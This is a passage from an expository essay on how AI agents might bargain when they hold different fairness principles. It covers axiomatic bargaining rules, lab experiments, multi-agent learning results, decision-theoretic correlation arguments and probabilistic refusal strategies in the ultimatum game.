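| Egalitarian | The one on the frontier where the smaller of *a* and *b* is highest | 50, 50 |
| Utilitarian | The one with the highest sum *a* + *b* | Any division of all 100 units |

Nash's rule selects 50–50 because that division gives the highest product of gains, 50 · 50 = 2,500. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Alice twice as much as Bob because her highest possible gain is 100 and his is 50. The utilitarian rule doesn't choose among the efficient divisions, since they all add up to 100.

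All four rules select efficient agreements and treat the parties alike, so these requirements don't distinguish between them. Only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same answer whatever units each party uses for its payoffs. If Bob doubles all his numbers without changing his preferences, the egalitarian rule switches from 50–50 to 66.7 for Alice and 33.3 for Bob, in the old units. The utilitarian rule, which previously ranked all efficient splits equally, now selects 50–50. An agent that uses the egalitarian or utilitarian rule therefore needs some way to compare its own payoffs with the other party's.

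The Nash rule satisfies an axiom called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates. The axiom requires a rule's selection to stay the same when options it did not select are removed. Without the cap on Bob's payoff, both rules would select 50–50. The cap removes only agreements that give him more than 50, so the Nash rule still selects 50–50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects 66.7–33.3 because the cap lowers Bob's best possible payoff from 100 to 50.

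A defender of Kalai–Smorodinsky can reply that a party's best possible result is relevant to what it can fairly ask for. Their rule satisfies a *monotonicity* axiom instead. Suppose that Alice's best possible result stays the same, and that for every payoff she might get, Bob can now get at least as much as before. Then Bob should not end up with less. Nash's rule can violate this. If the frontier runs in straight lines from 0 for Alice and 100 for Bob, through 75 each, to 100 for Alice and 0 for Bob, Nash's rule gives them 75 each. If their options then improve so that the frontier runs straight from 0 for Alice and 100 for Bob to 100 for Alice and 70 for Bob, Nash's rule selects the far end and cuts Bob's payoff to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them 76.9. (Stastny and colleagues credit it with a broader property, that better options never make either party worse off. But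 in the earlier example, lifting the cap on Bob's payoff would cost Alice 16.7 units.)

Neither axiom is obviously the right one, so with the cap in place Alice can sincerely claim 66.7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Bob can sincerely claim 50 under Nash's. Their claims add up to 116.7, so both get nothing, although each has followed an impartial rule. If they had swapped rules, they would have claimed 50 and 33.3, leaving 16.7 units unclaimed, which is a much smaller loss. Different principles do the most damage when each party follows the one that favours it, which is likely if the parties or their developers choose principles with their own interests in mind.

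Bargainers who share a principle can still make incompatible demands. Suppose Alice and Bob both use Nash's rule to divide 100 units with no cap, but she believes she would get 20 if they failed to agree, and he believes she would get 0. She claims 60 and he claims 50, which adds up to more than 100 because they disagree about what she would get without a deal.

### Which principle people settle on

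Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tested whether people keep to a fairness principle once they are used to it. Groups of 12 students played a demand game on computers, changing partners after each round. They played for lottery tickets, each worth a 1 percent chance of winning $10. One role could earn at most 10 tickets in a game and the other at most 5, and every student played both roles. The researchers chose the set of possible agreements so that each of the four principles implied a clearly different agreement.

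| Principle | Tickets for the two roles |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1, 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8, 3.4 |
| Nash | 8.4, 2.9 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9, 2.1 |

Each group began with ten practice games against computer opponents whose demands gradually approached one of these four answers. The students then played 40 games against each other. The practice games got groups to start near any of the four answers, but the egalitarian and utilitarian divisions did not last. Groups that practised on the egalitarian division started an average of 0.7 tickets away from it and finished 2.6 away. Groups that practised on Nash's solution finished 0.1 tickets away from it, and those that practised on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution finished 0.8 away.

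Groups typically finished very close to one of the game's 12 Nash equilibria, which ranged from 6.3–3.6 to 9.3–2.5. That range includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions but not the other two. In the 100-unit game, every efficient division is an equilibrium. The students' game had far fewer equilibria because the experimenters let demands slightly beyond the feasible limit succeed with a probability that fell as the demands rose.

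With a blurred boundary, a player gains by raising its demand by 1 percent as long as this lowers the chance of agreement by less than 1 percent. At the egalitarian division, the player in the stronger role could do this at little risk, because moving from there to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give that player 2.7 more tickets and the other only 0.7 fewer. Demands kept shifting until neither player could gain by asking for more. If the blurred strip is narrow, this happens near the point on the frontier where a 1 percent gain for one player means a 1 percent loss for the other. That point is Nash's solution, where the product of the players' gains is highest. Self-interested players can therefore drift towards Nash's solution when they aren't sure exactly how much they can divide, even if neither thinks it fair.

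This drift took many rounds and a lot of feedback. The students could see one another's most recent demands, and most groups also had an indicator showing how much any demand would earn against those demands. Groups without the indicator behaved in much the same way, but Binmore and colleagues concede that their display may have made adjusting to recent demands focal. Two agents that meet only once cannot adjust this way.

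The students' ideas of fairness seem to have come partly from the games themselves. When students were asked afterwards what would be fair, the median answer in each group was close to the group's final median claim, so groups that had settled on different divisions also considered different divisions fair. (Only 89 of the 252 students thought that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation rather than use whatever bargaining power they had.) If AI agents learn in the same way, two agents trained in separate populations could sincerely hold incompatible views of what is fair.

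People who disagree about what is fair can still reach a deal if they can negotiate. In *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016), 172 subjects played department heads dividing a salary budget. The one who had done better in a quiz could point to a precedent for a 75–25 split, while the other could argue for half. Their settlements mostly fell between these two focal points, even when the better performer could make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. Two programs that simply submit their fair shares, without negotiating, cannot compromise in this way.

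### Learning agents with different principles

Stastny and colleagues studied learning agents that differ over which principle should pick the agreement, which they call *normative disagreement*. Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose B or S. They get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 and 2 if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. A utilitarian favours B because the total is 5 rather than 4, while an egalitarian favours S because the payoffs are equal. Under Nash's rule, the players would toss a coin that both can see to decide between B and S. This gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of those payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 if they always chose B or always chose S.

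The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, to train agents on four repeated games. Two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, agents on a grid can gain by taking each other's coins. The other two are the B-or-S game and an asymmetric Coin Game. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the agents earn the most in total by always collecting a coin together, but one of them benefits more than the other. A principle that penalises inequality lets the agent that benefits less sometimes take another coin for itself.

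Some of the agents learned with LOLA, a method that accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what the other agent learns. Others used a version of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a specified principle and punishes departures from it. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately, as would happen if two companies deployed negotiating systems without consulting each other.

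In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same principle, and much worse if they followed different ones. The LOLA agents had no assigned principle, but in the B-or-S game different training runs settled on different outcomes, so agents from different runs failed to coordinate.

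The tit-for-tat agents' results in the asymmetric Coin Game depended on which agent held which principle. On a scale from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best result by the standard of at least one of the principles), pairs that shared a principle scored 0.82 or 0.95. Mismatched pairs scored 0.12 with the principles assigned one way round and 0.92 with them reversed. Similarly, in the 100-unit example, the claims totalled 116.7 or 83.3, and they clashed only when each party held the principle that favoured it. Punishment probably made the bad case worse, because Stastny and colleagues observed that agents in this game sometimes mistook another agent's attempt to follow an impartial principle for cheating, and retaliated.

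Their remedy was to give an agent a set of acceptable principles instead of a single one. Before punishing, the agent checks whether the other is just following a different principle. If so, it picks again at random from its own set. When at least one agent could do this, scores in the asymmetric Coin Game ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable principle in common. The experiments used small networks choosing between two principles, and the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards exactly. The results therefore illustrate the problem and a possible remedy, but don't show how often the problem would arise or the remedy would work in practice.

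Flexibility also has a disadvantage, because an agent that accepts either principle will end up following the inequality-averse one if it meets an agent that accepts nothing else. A developer who expects other agents to be flexible therefore has a reason to make its own agent rigid. If every developer does this, the agents make conflicting demands, and the choice of principle becomes a bargaining problem itself.

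Better engineering can't fully remove this trade-off. Suppose that in the example with the cap, Alice insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Bob on Nash's rule. Suppose also that each rule's pair of policies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by switching policies while the other follows the rule. Then Alice can't get more than 50 against Bob's policy. If she could, someone in her position who was following Nash's rule would gain by switching to her policy, and the pair of Nash policies would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, Bob can't get more than 33.3 against Alice's policy, so at least 16.7 units are wasted. Stastny and colleagues note that limits of this kind apply even when the agents can communicate. To do better against agents that follow other principles, an agent has to adopt a policy that some of them could exploit.

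## Judging whether the other side will reason the same way

An impartial rule gives Alice and Bob 50 each in the plain 100-unit game, but Alice still needs to know whether Bob will follow such a rule. According to one argument, she can find out by examining her own reasoning. If both agents are capable and face the same problem with the same information, whatever convinces her should convince him too. They will then make the same demand, and when demands are sure to match, the best one is 50.

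The argument was originally about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, illustrates it with two artificial agents that run identical source code but can't affect each other. Each knows the other will make the same choice, so either both will be friendly or both aggressive. Since both prefer the friendly outcome, each should be friendly. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality* in 1983.

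Yudkowsky is similarly optimistic about bargaining. He expects sound reasoning about fair division to work against every kind of opponent, and thinks agents race to commit only if they would respond foolishly to an opponent that seemed committed. One defender of his approach expects AIs, and even aliens, to coordinate most of the time and rarely race to commit.

### Evidence, effects and algorithms

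Whether Alice should act on the argument depends on her *decision theory*, her standard for what makes one choice better than another. Under evidential decision theory, she judges each demand by what she would expect to happen if she learned that she had made it. If Bob reasons as she does, learning that she had demanded 50 would be good evidence that he had too. Under causal decision theory, she considers only the effects of her demand, and a demand that Bob can't see has no effect on his. Logical decision theories treat her choice as the output of an algorithm that Bob may be running too. If he is, her choice determines the algorithm's output for both of them, even though no signal passes between them.

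Many people find this last idea strange. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that someone with an exact copy light-years away could seemingly write on a whiteboard there, because the copy would write the same thing. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a set of comments on his essay, attributes the apparent magic to a faulty framing of the situation. But DiGiovanni considers it a substantive claim that an agent should regard itself as an algorithm rather than as one particular thing running it, and far from obvious that this view is better. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a version called functional decision theory. A referee of their paper for a philosophy journal later published the review as *On Functional Decision Theory*, to explain why the theory has struggled to win over academic philosophers and why the referee thinks it is wrong.

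The argument for a fair demand works if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, even if it doesn't determine his.

### How much correlation it takes

Let *r* be the probability that Bob will copy Alice's demand, whatever it is. Otherwise he is uncorrelated with her, and she has the same kind of credences about him as before. If disagreement is worth 0, the expected value of demanding *x* is

*V*(*x*) = *r* · *c*(*x*) + (1 − *r*) · *x* · *p*(*x*)

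where *p*(*x*) is the chance that her demand is compatible with an uncorrelated Bob's. The term *c*(*x*) is what she gets against a copy, which is *x* for demands up to 50 and 0 for anything higher.

| Credences about an uncorrelated Bob | Value of demanding 50 | Value of demanding 70 | 50 is better if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on 30, 0.25 on 50, 0.05 on 70 | 47.5 + 2.5*r* | 49(1 − *r*) | 0.03 |
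| 0.95 on 30, 0.05 on 50 | 50 | 66.5(1 − *r*) | 0.25 |
| 1 on 30 | 50 | 70(1 − *r*) | 0.29 |

With the top row's credences, demanding 70 is only 1.5 units better than demanding 50 when there is no chance of facing a copy, so a 3 percent chance is enough to make Alice demand half. With the second row's credences, she needs a chance of about 25 percent. The threshold is lower if the agents lose something by disagreeing. If each loses 50 units, for example, it drops from 0.25 to 0.12 in the second row. Once *r* is above one half, 50 beats every higher demand, whatever Alice believes about an uncorrelated Bob, because a higher demand gets nothing from a copy, and against anyone else it succeeds no more often than 50 does and yields at most twice as much.

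Correlation can also stop Alice from conceding too much, though it has to be stronger. If she is sure that an uncorrelated Bob would demand 70, she can get 30 by demanding 30, while demanding 50 has an expected value of 50*r*. She should demand 50 only if *r* is above 0.6.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Myerson's payoffs, being aggressive always earns 2 more than being friendly against an uncorrelated player, while two friendly copies each get only 1 more than two aggressive ones. Being friendly is therefore better only if *r* is above two-thirds. Alice can need much less correlation in bargaining because demanding 70 is risky even without it.

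A causal decision theorist does not treat *r* as a reason to switch to 50, because switching would not change what Bob does. Suppose *r* is 0.1, Alice has the top row's credences, and she expects to demand 70. She expects a copy to demand 70 too, and holds that fixed while comparing her options. Demanding 70 has an expected value of 44.1 and demanding 50 has an expected value of 42.75, so she stays with 70. An evidential decision theorist with the same beliefs would reason that if she demanded 50, a copy would too. This raises the expected value of demanding 50 to 47.75, so she would switch.

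If the causal decision theorist had initially expected to demand 50, she would have stayed with 50, because its expected payoff would be 47.75, compared with 44.1 for switching. Causal decision theory is therefore compatible with fair demands, but a causal decision theorist who expects to make a greedy demand has no reason to change it in this case.

An evidential decision theorist should include in *r* only the correlation that remains once she has taken account of what she knows about her own reasoning. Suppose Alice and Bob both learned from human writing that favours equal splits, which makes each of them more likely to demand 50. If Alice knows about this shared background, she should already have allowed for it in her credences, and choosing 50 may give her no further evidence about Bob. DiGiovanni, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about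 game / decision theory* (2023), uses this reasoning, known as the Tickle Defense, against claims that people's everyday choices are often correlated in a way that should guide action.

### Why capable agents may not reason alike

In that essay, DiGiovanni mainly criticizes the hope that everyone will settle on the Fair Policy, which is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers often enough that no one gains by making them. He grants, for the sake of argument, that all agents who want a fair division have the same one in mind. He argues that if they have to commit before communicating, the hope still depends on virtually all of them sharing a decision procedure and reasoning that their own choice of the Fair Policy brings about the same choice in others.

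A decision procedure is the whole process by which an agent gets from evidence to a choice, and agents with the same decision theory can have different decision procedures. They may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. Suppose Alice and Bob are both evidential decision theorists, and both put *r* at 0.2. Alice has the top row's credences, so she demands 50. Bob has studied Alice's record of small deals and has the second row's credences about her. For him, demanding 70 has an expected value of 53.2, compared with 50 for demanding 50, so he demands 70 and they both get nothing. If they had also shared their evidence and their way of interpreting it, they would have been close to copies of each other, but that requires much more than agreeing on decision theory.

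Timing is another difficulty. DiGiovanni finds it reasonable to expect arbitrarily capable agents to converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem. But an AI could become powerful enough to join a high-stakes negotiation long before it is that capable, and pressure to commit early would leave it less time to think.

It isn't clear that there is a single most effective way to bargain, either. The success of a bargaining method depends on the opponents it meets, whereas a good method for factoring numbers works for anyone. Suppose one developer trains an agent among opponents of whom 80 percent demand 30 and the rest demand 50. Demanding 70 earns an average of 56, so training favours it. Another developer's training population is evenly divided between the same two demands, so demanding 70 earns an average of only 35 and training favours demanding 50. Both agents have learned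 the best response to their own training opponents, but their demands will clash if they meet. The students Binmore and colleagues studied seem to have picked up their ideas of fairness from their groups in much the same way.

Training may not produce agents that give any weight to *r*. DiGiovanni cites an example by Scott Garrabrant, in which an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent that tries to predict and imitate it. The first agent occasionally defects (acts aggressively) at random. Its opponent can't predict these random moves, so they earn it more, and the agent learns to defect more often. The opponent then learns to expect defection. The same process would not undo an even split of 100 units, because a random demand of 70 would earn nothing against a demand of 50. The example still shows that an agent can learn by trial and error to ignore a correlation that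 an evidential reasoner would use. Bell and colleagues (2021), whom DiGiovanni also cites, proved that under certain assumptions, one common family of reinforcement learning methods can settle only on policies that still look best to an agent that expects to follow them. The causal decision theorist above judged her demand of 70 in the same way.

In later work, DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents may form several clusters, and that an agent can predict others from its own reasoning only within its own cluster. Suppose there are ten equally common clusters, members of the same cluster always make the same demand, and Alice can't tell which cluster Bob belongs to. Then *r* is 0.1. That is high enough for her to demand half if she has the top row's credences, but with the second row's she demands 70, because doing so is then worth 59.85. If everyone in her cluster has those confident credences,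 they all demand 70 and get nothing whenever they meet each other.

These objections leave Alice with some reason to demand half, since none of them shows that *r* is below 3 percent. They do more to weaken the prediction that capable agents will rarely fight, which requires nearly every agent to reach the same conclusion, including agents that ignore *r* and agents confident that the other side will give in. DiGiovanni himself expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time. He does not think aggressive demands will be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. That wider acceptance is an ordinary expected-value reason to be fair, and it would apply even if *r* were zero.

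### Whether ideas of fairness converge

DiGiovanni concedes that fair-minded agents will agree on what is fair, but this may be too generous. Martín Soto points out that an agent that bases its demand on information about the other side does better against some opponents but becomes easier for others to exploit. Any rule for how responsive to be must depend on the agent's beliefs about whom it will meet, so agents with different initial beliefs may adopt incompatible policies. Soto compares this to agents insisting on different notions of fairness. He says he has found no convincing argument that most superintelligent AIs will converge on beliefs or notions of fairness that let them coordinate.

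One commenter in the online discussions of these ideas argues that symmetry provides common ground. An agent bargaining with aliens, the commenter says, probably shouldn't revise its idea of fairness just because they keep rejecting its offers, and it certainly shouldn't move towards anything asymmetric. Requiring symmetry would rule out a 70–30 split in the plain 100-unit game, but it would not settle the example in which Bob's payoff has a cap, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are both symmetric and still conflict there.

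Another commenter accused DiGiovanni of inconsistency. DiGiovanni argues that causal decision theorists need not lose out to logical decision theorists, because they can commit in advance to acting the same way. The commenter asked why, if so, they should have any trouble bargaining. DiGiovanni answers that committing has benefits through its effects. This seems to meet the objection. A commitment to demand 50 might influence Bob if he can see it, but otherwise it does nothing to make his reasoning more like Alice's.

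Two other reasons for restraint came up in the same exchange. Alice may have Bob's source code and be able to simulate him refusing a high demand, or she may conclude from experience or general reasoning that most agents accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities are important. Both give Alice information about what Bob will accept, so they lower her estimate of what a high demand is worth even if Bob doesn't reason as she does.

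The defenders don't yet have a formal theory that settles the matter. When someone asked how to derive the predicted outcomes mathematically from logical decision theory, another participant recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem.

### When correlation is all the parties have

Treutlein studies an extreme case in which agents can't communicate, observe each other or enforce an agreement. A very large universe probably contains many agents who reason much as humans do but have different goals and are too far away for any contact. If a person devotes some effort to those agents' goals, this is evidence that they are devoting some effort to hers, and everyone could benefit.

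In his simplest example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can divide their units between her goals and his. Alice gains 1 for every unit that either of them spends on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, and each person who spends *y* units on them adds √(2*y*) to his payoff. If both spend everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16. Under the Nash solution, with this outcome as the disagreement point, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85.

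If *r* is the probability that Alice and Bob will each copy the other's decision to cooperate or not, Alice gives up a certain 1.85 by cooperating, for a chance *r* of gaining 3.15. She gains on average only if *r* is above 0.59, and Bob only if it is above 0.64. These thresholds are much higher than the 0.03 in the 100-unit game because Alice and Bob can each do reasonably well alone, whereas incompatible demands in that game leave both players with nothing.

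Cooperation can also depend on how many agents there are. In another of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to be one of two types. Each can either produce 2 for every player, including itself, or produce 3 for every player of its own type, including itself, and nothing for the other type. Players of the same type always act alike. With just one other player, a player gets 4.5 on average by being selfish and 4 by cooperating, even if the two types' choices are perfectly correlated. With ten others, it gets 22 by cooperating and 18 on average by being selfish, because what it produces for itself is now a small part of its total.

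Treutlein also considers agents who don't reason this way at all. In his model, Alice can ignore them when comparing her options, because they contribute the same amount whatever she does. But in the 100-unit game, she can't ignore an uncorrelated Bob, because his demand determines whether hers succeeds.

Even perfect correlation does not determine which compromise to choose. Treutlein analyses this problem using *dependency equilibria*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share beliefs about how their actions are correlated, and every action they might take has the highest expected payoff given what it indicates about the others' actions. Generalising a theorem of Spohn's, Treutlein shows that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In the 100-unit game, both players get 0 in the Nash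 equilibrium where each demands 100, so every efficient division is a dependency equilibrium. For example, a 70–30 split is one if Alice believes that Bob will demand 30 if she demands 70, but all 100 if she demands anything else, and Bob has matching beliefs about her.

Correlated agents therefore still need a focal point, and Treutlein argues the Nash solution could be one. It is simple and follows from axioms that agents anywhere might find plausible. It also emerges from a standard model in which two parties take turns making offers, as the risk of negotiations breaking down in each round approaches zero. Treutlein thinks a solution economists have already found is more likely to occur to others, and his Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He admits that Nash's fame and earlier publication may partly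 explain this. The count seems weak evidence about distant civilisations, since all the papers come from one academic tradition.

His more substantial objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that it can ignore how many agents share a goal. Suppose three agents must divide one unit between two goals, one shared by two of the agents and the other held by the third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives half a unit to each goal, while Nash's rule gives two-thirds to the shared goal.

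But the Nash solution isn't always stable. In one of Treutlein's three-player examples, it gives the players 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, although the two who get 4.33 could guarantee themselves 5 each by cooperating only with each other. An agent in their position has to guess both which rule the others will use and which group they will cooperate with.

Treutlein calls his expectation that others will find the same solution a judgement of psychological plausibility. He lists as an open question whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference "if I choose the Nash solution, others probably will too". This is difficult partly because Bob, who reasons similarly but not identically to Alice, is trying to draw the same kind of inference about her. Alice can't simply estimate *r* and then choose, because what she should expect from Bob may depend on how she has committed to respond to what he does.

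## Responding to an offer that seems unfair

A responder in the ultimatum game can't change an offer it has already received, but its policy can still affect what it gets, because the proposer may have chosen the offer by predicting its response. Suppose the two are dividing 10 units in whole numbers. If the responder accepts anything above 0, a proposer that knows this offers 1 and keeps 9. A responder that follows the Fair Policy with a fair share of 5 instead accepts offers of 5 or more and refuses lower offers often enough to make them unprofitable for the proposer.

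Yudkowsky argues that causal and evidential decision theorists both end up accepting every offer. Once an offer of 1 has arrived, refusing it can't cause a better offer and wouldn't be evidence of one either. A responder that follows a logical decision theory can consider, even after seeing the offer, that the proposer may have predicted its policy. A causal decision theorist would have to commit to the Fair Policy beforehand.

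### Refusing just often enough

A responder could refuse every offer below 5. This would deter a proposer that knew about it from offering less, but if the proposer sincerely thought that 4.99 was fair, both would get nothing because they disagreed about a hundredth of a unit. Yudkowsky's alternative is to refuse at random, so that if the proposer tries to keep *k* units, where *k* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/*k*.

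| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (always accepts) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | just under 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.71 | just under 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 0.625 | just under 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.56 | just under 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

The proposer's average is *k* times the chance of acceptance, and *k* · 5/*k* is 5 whatever *k* is. Since the responder accepts slightly less often than that, every greedy offer earns the proposer slightly less than the 5 it could have had for certain. To make "just under" precise, Yudkowsky suggests raising 5/*k* to the power 1.01. The proposer then averages 4.99 if it tries to keep 6 and 4.97 if it tries to keep 9. The penalty is deliberately small, because a low offer may come from an honest difference of opinion. (Calvillo and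 Burgeno's students punished low offers much more heavily.)

In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee of a financial technology company describes trying this at work. Before a performance review, the employee told their manager that they would stay with a probability of 100 percent after the top rating, 90 percent after an average one, 70 percent after a below-average one, and 50 percent if put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, which the manager never saw, and stayed. With a stranger, an unseen roll would be a weakness, because a responder does better by accepting once the offer is final and so has a reason to lie about the result.

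### A bet on who is making the offers

Whether the Fair Policy pays depends on how many proposers adjust to it. Let *r* now stand for the share of proposers who do. They offer 5 to an enforcer (a responder who follows the Fair Policy) and 1 to a responder who accepts everything. The rest offer 2 to everyone. An enforcer accepts an offer of 2 about 62.5 percent of the time, so that offer is worth 1.25 to it on average. The two policies therefore earn:

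- enforcing: 5*r* + 1.25(1 − *r*)
- accepting everything: *r* + 2(1 − *r*)

Enforcing earns more if *r* is above 0.75/4.75, or about 0.16. A responder who always refused offers below 5 would need *r* to be above 0.33, because it would get nothing from the proposers who always offer 2. As one commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected, a flat refusal would deter a calculating proposer just as well as a random refusal would, but the responder loses more with a flat refusal when it meets a proposer it can't deter.

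The bet gets riskier if refusing leads to a fight. When disagreement gives each side *d* instead of 0, the responder can deter a proposer who wants to keep *k* by accepting with a probability just under (5 − *d*)/(*k* − *d*). With *d* at −50, the responder needs to refuse an offer of 2 only about 5 percent of the time. But each refusal does so much damage that enforcing is worthwhile only if *r* is above 0.40.

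Deterrence also weakens when proposers can't tell enforcers from everyone else. In Yudkowsky's example, enforcers accept an offer of $3 out of $10 with 70 percent probability, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. "Doves" accept it with 90 percent probability, which gives the proposer $6.30. Once more than 1 responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. Enforcers can compensate by refusing more often, unless more than 5/9 of responders accept anything. In that case, a proposer does better by keeping $9 than by offering half, even if all the other responders refuse.

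Some proposers will have fixed their offers before they learn the responder's policy. A commenter imagined one replying that it had already locked in an offer of a fifth and hoped the responder's random draw would favor accepting. Refusing can't change that offer, though a proposer that expected to meet many responders with this policy would have had less reason to lock it in. A critic of a similar proposal argued that committing to one's own idea of fairness is just an attempt to win a commitment race, not a way to avoid one. If the other side has already committed to a different split, the second commitment only prevents a trade that would have benefited both.

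The Fair Policy differs from an ordinary attempt to win a race because it usually accepts the other side's terms and asks for no more than half. But a responder who can influence proposers might gain by demanding more. Yudkowsky grants that a proposer who makes the best offer against a predicted policy would give $9 to a responder known to refuse anything less. He argues that proposers should therefore follow the Fair Policy too. If a responder insists on $9, the proposer should offer it with a probability of at most about 55 percent, so that the responder averages no more than $5. This protects the even split when both sides use the policy and agree on what is fair. However, the greedy responder may do only slightly worse than one who accepts half, so a few proposers who give in completely would make greedy demands profitable, just as a few doves make low offers profitable.

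### When the proposer can try again

The calculation also assumes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A reader of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), which develops Yudkowsky's rule further, described how a proposer could exploit a responder that judges each new offer separately. In the 10-unit game, the proposer would first ask to keep 9, then 8 if the responder refused, and so on down to 5. With the acceptance probabilities in the table, the proposer would average 8.33 units and the responder 1.67.

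If the responder instead insists on at least 5 after its first refusal, the proposer can open by asking for 9, get it about half the time, and otherwise settle for an even split, averaging about 7. The remedy suggested in the discussion was for the responder to refuse every opening offer from such a proposer, explain this policy, and randomise its response only when an offer is really final.

This works only if the responder can tell which offer is final. The reader pointed out that a proposer might improve its offer for honest reasons, perhaps because its alternative had turned out worse than expected. A responder that never reopened talks would miss good deals, but always reopening them would encourage the tactic, and nobody in the exchange had a rule that avoided both problems.

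### Concessions between parties who honestly disagree

Random refusal sometimes leaves the parties with no deal. In Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), they settle for a worse deal instead.

His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Myerson's, played for four rounds by agents that can read each other's source code and reach binding agreements. If both are always aggressive, each gets 8 in total. If both are always friendly, each gets 12, which Alice considers fair. Suppose Bob offers to be friendly in only three rounds if Alice is friendly in all four. She would get 9 and he would get 14. This is still better for her than 8, but if she accepted, no agent that could read her code would offer her more.

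Now suppose Bob sincerely believes that a fair outcome would give Alice 11 and himself 13. (The game can't produce exactly these payoffs, because they add up to 24 and only constant friendliness produces that much, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.) If Alice agreed, she would give other agents a reason to adopt Bob's idea of fairness. But she can safely accept an outcome that gives her 10 and Bob 11, because he would have got 12 by agreeing with her. Bob can accept it too, because Alice gets less than the 11 he thought she deserved. Although they both think this outcome is unfair, it gives each of them more than 8.

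A commenter reached a similar result with random refusal. Suppose Bob proposes 11 for Alice and 13 for himself, and each gets 8 if she refuses. If she accepts 80 percent of the time, Bob averages 12 and Alice averages 10.4. She would need to accept slightly less often for his proposal to be a losing one.

In Yudkowsky's general procedure, each party lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both parties, though the party making the list may lose more at each step. His example begins 100–100, 98–99, 96–98. The parties go down their lists until they find an outcome both can accept. If their ideas of fairness are too far apart, they end in disagreement.

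The size of the steps affects how much they lose. Suppose Alice thinks 50–50 is fair in the 100-unit game, while Bob thinks he should get more. The *penalty* is the amount the other side loses for each unit a party gives up. Yudkowsky's list has a penalty of 0.5. The table shows their payoffs, Alice's first, if both use the same penalty and can concede fractions of a unit.

| Bob's idea of his fair share | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 0.1 | No penalty |
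|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 60 | 30, 40 | 38.9, 48.9 | 40, 50 |
| 70 | 10, 30 | 27.8, 47.8 | 30, 50 |

With either positive penalty, Bob does best by claiming 50. Smaller penalties waste less when the disagreement is honest. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, proposed a variant with no penalty, in which each party gets what the other considers its fair share. But Bob then gets 50 whatever he claims. Another commenter pointed out that an agent in that position might choose the claim that hurts Alice most, so even a tiny penalty is safer than none.

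This procedure would help in the earlier example, where Bob's payoff can't exceed 50 and both players get nothing because Alice's Kalai–Smorodinsky claim clashes with his Nash claim. With a very small penalty, Alice would get almost 50 and Bob almost 33.3. By Stastny and colleagues' argument, they can't get more than that if they each insist on their own rule.

Honest disagreement about fairness could waste much more in practice. One reader of Samin's post noted that random refusal wastes little in the ultimatum game when the players' ideas of fairness fall within a reasonable range. The reader argued that in a complicated negotiation it could be almost as bad as never giving in, unless the agents revise those ideas. But an agent that revises them in response to refusals might become exploitable again.

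Alice also has to know what Bob stands to gain, including from other people. Yudkowsky gives the example of selling a buyer half as many paperclips at a lower, less fair price. This doesn't penalize the buyer if they can get the same offer from another seller and end up with all the paperclips for less.

### A formal version

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a general bargaining procedure. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains every outcome in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure considers only the outcomes in every player's fair set and arbitrarily chooses one on the Pareto frontier of those outcomes.

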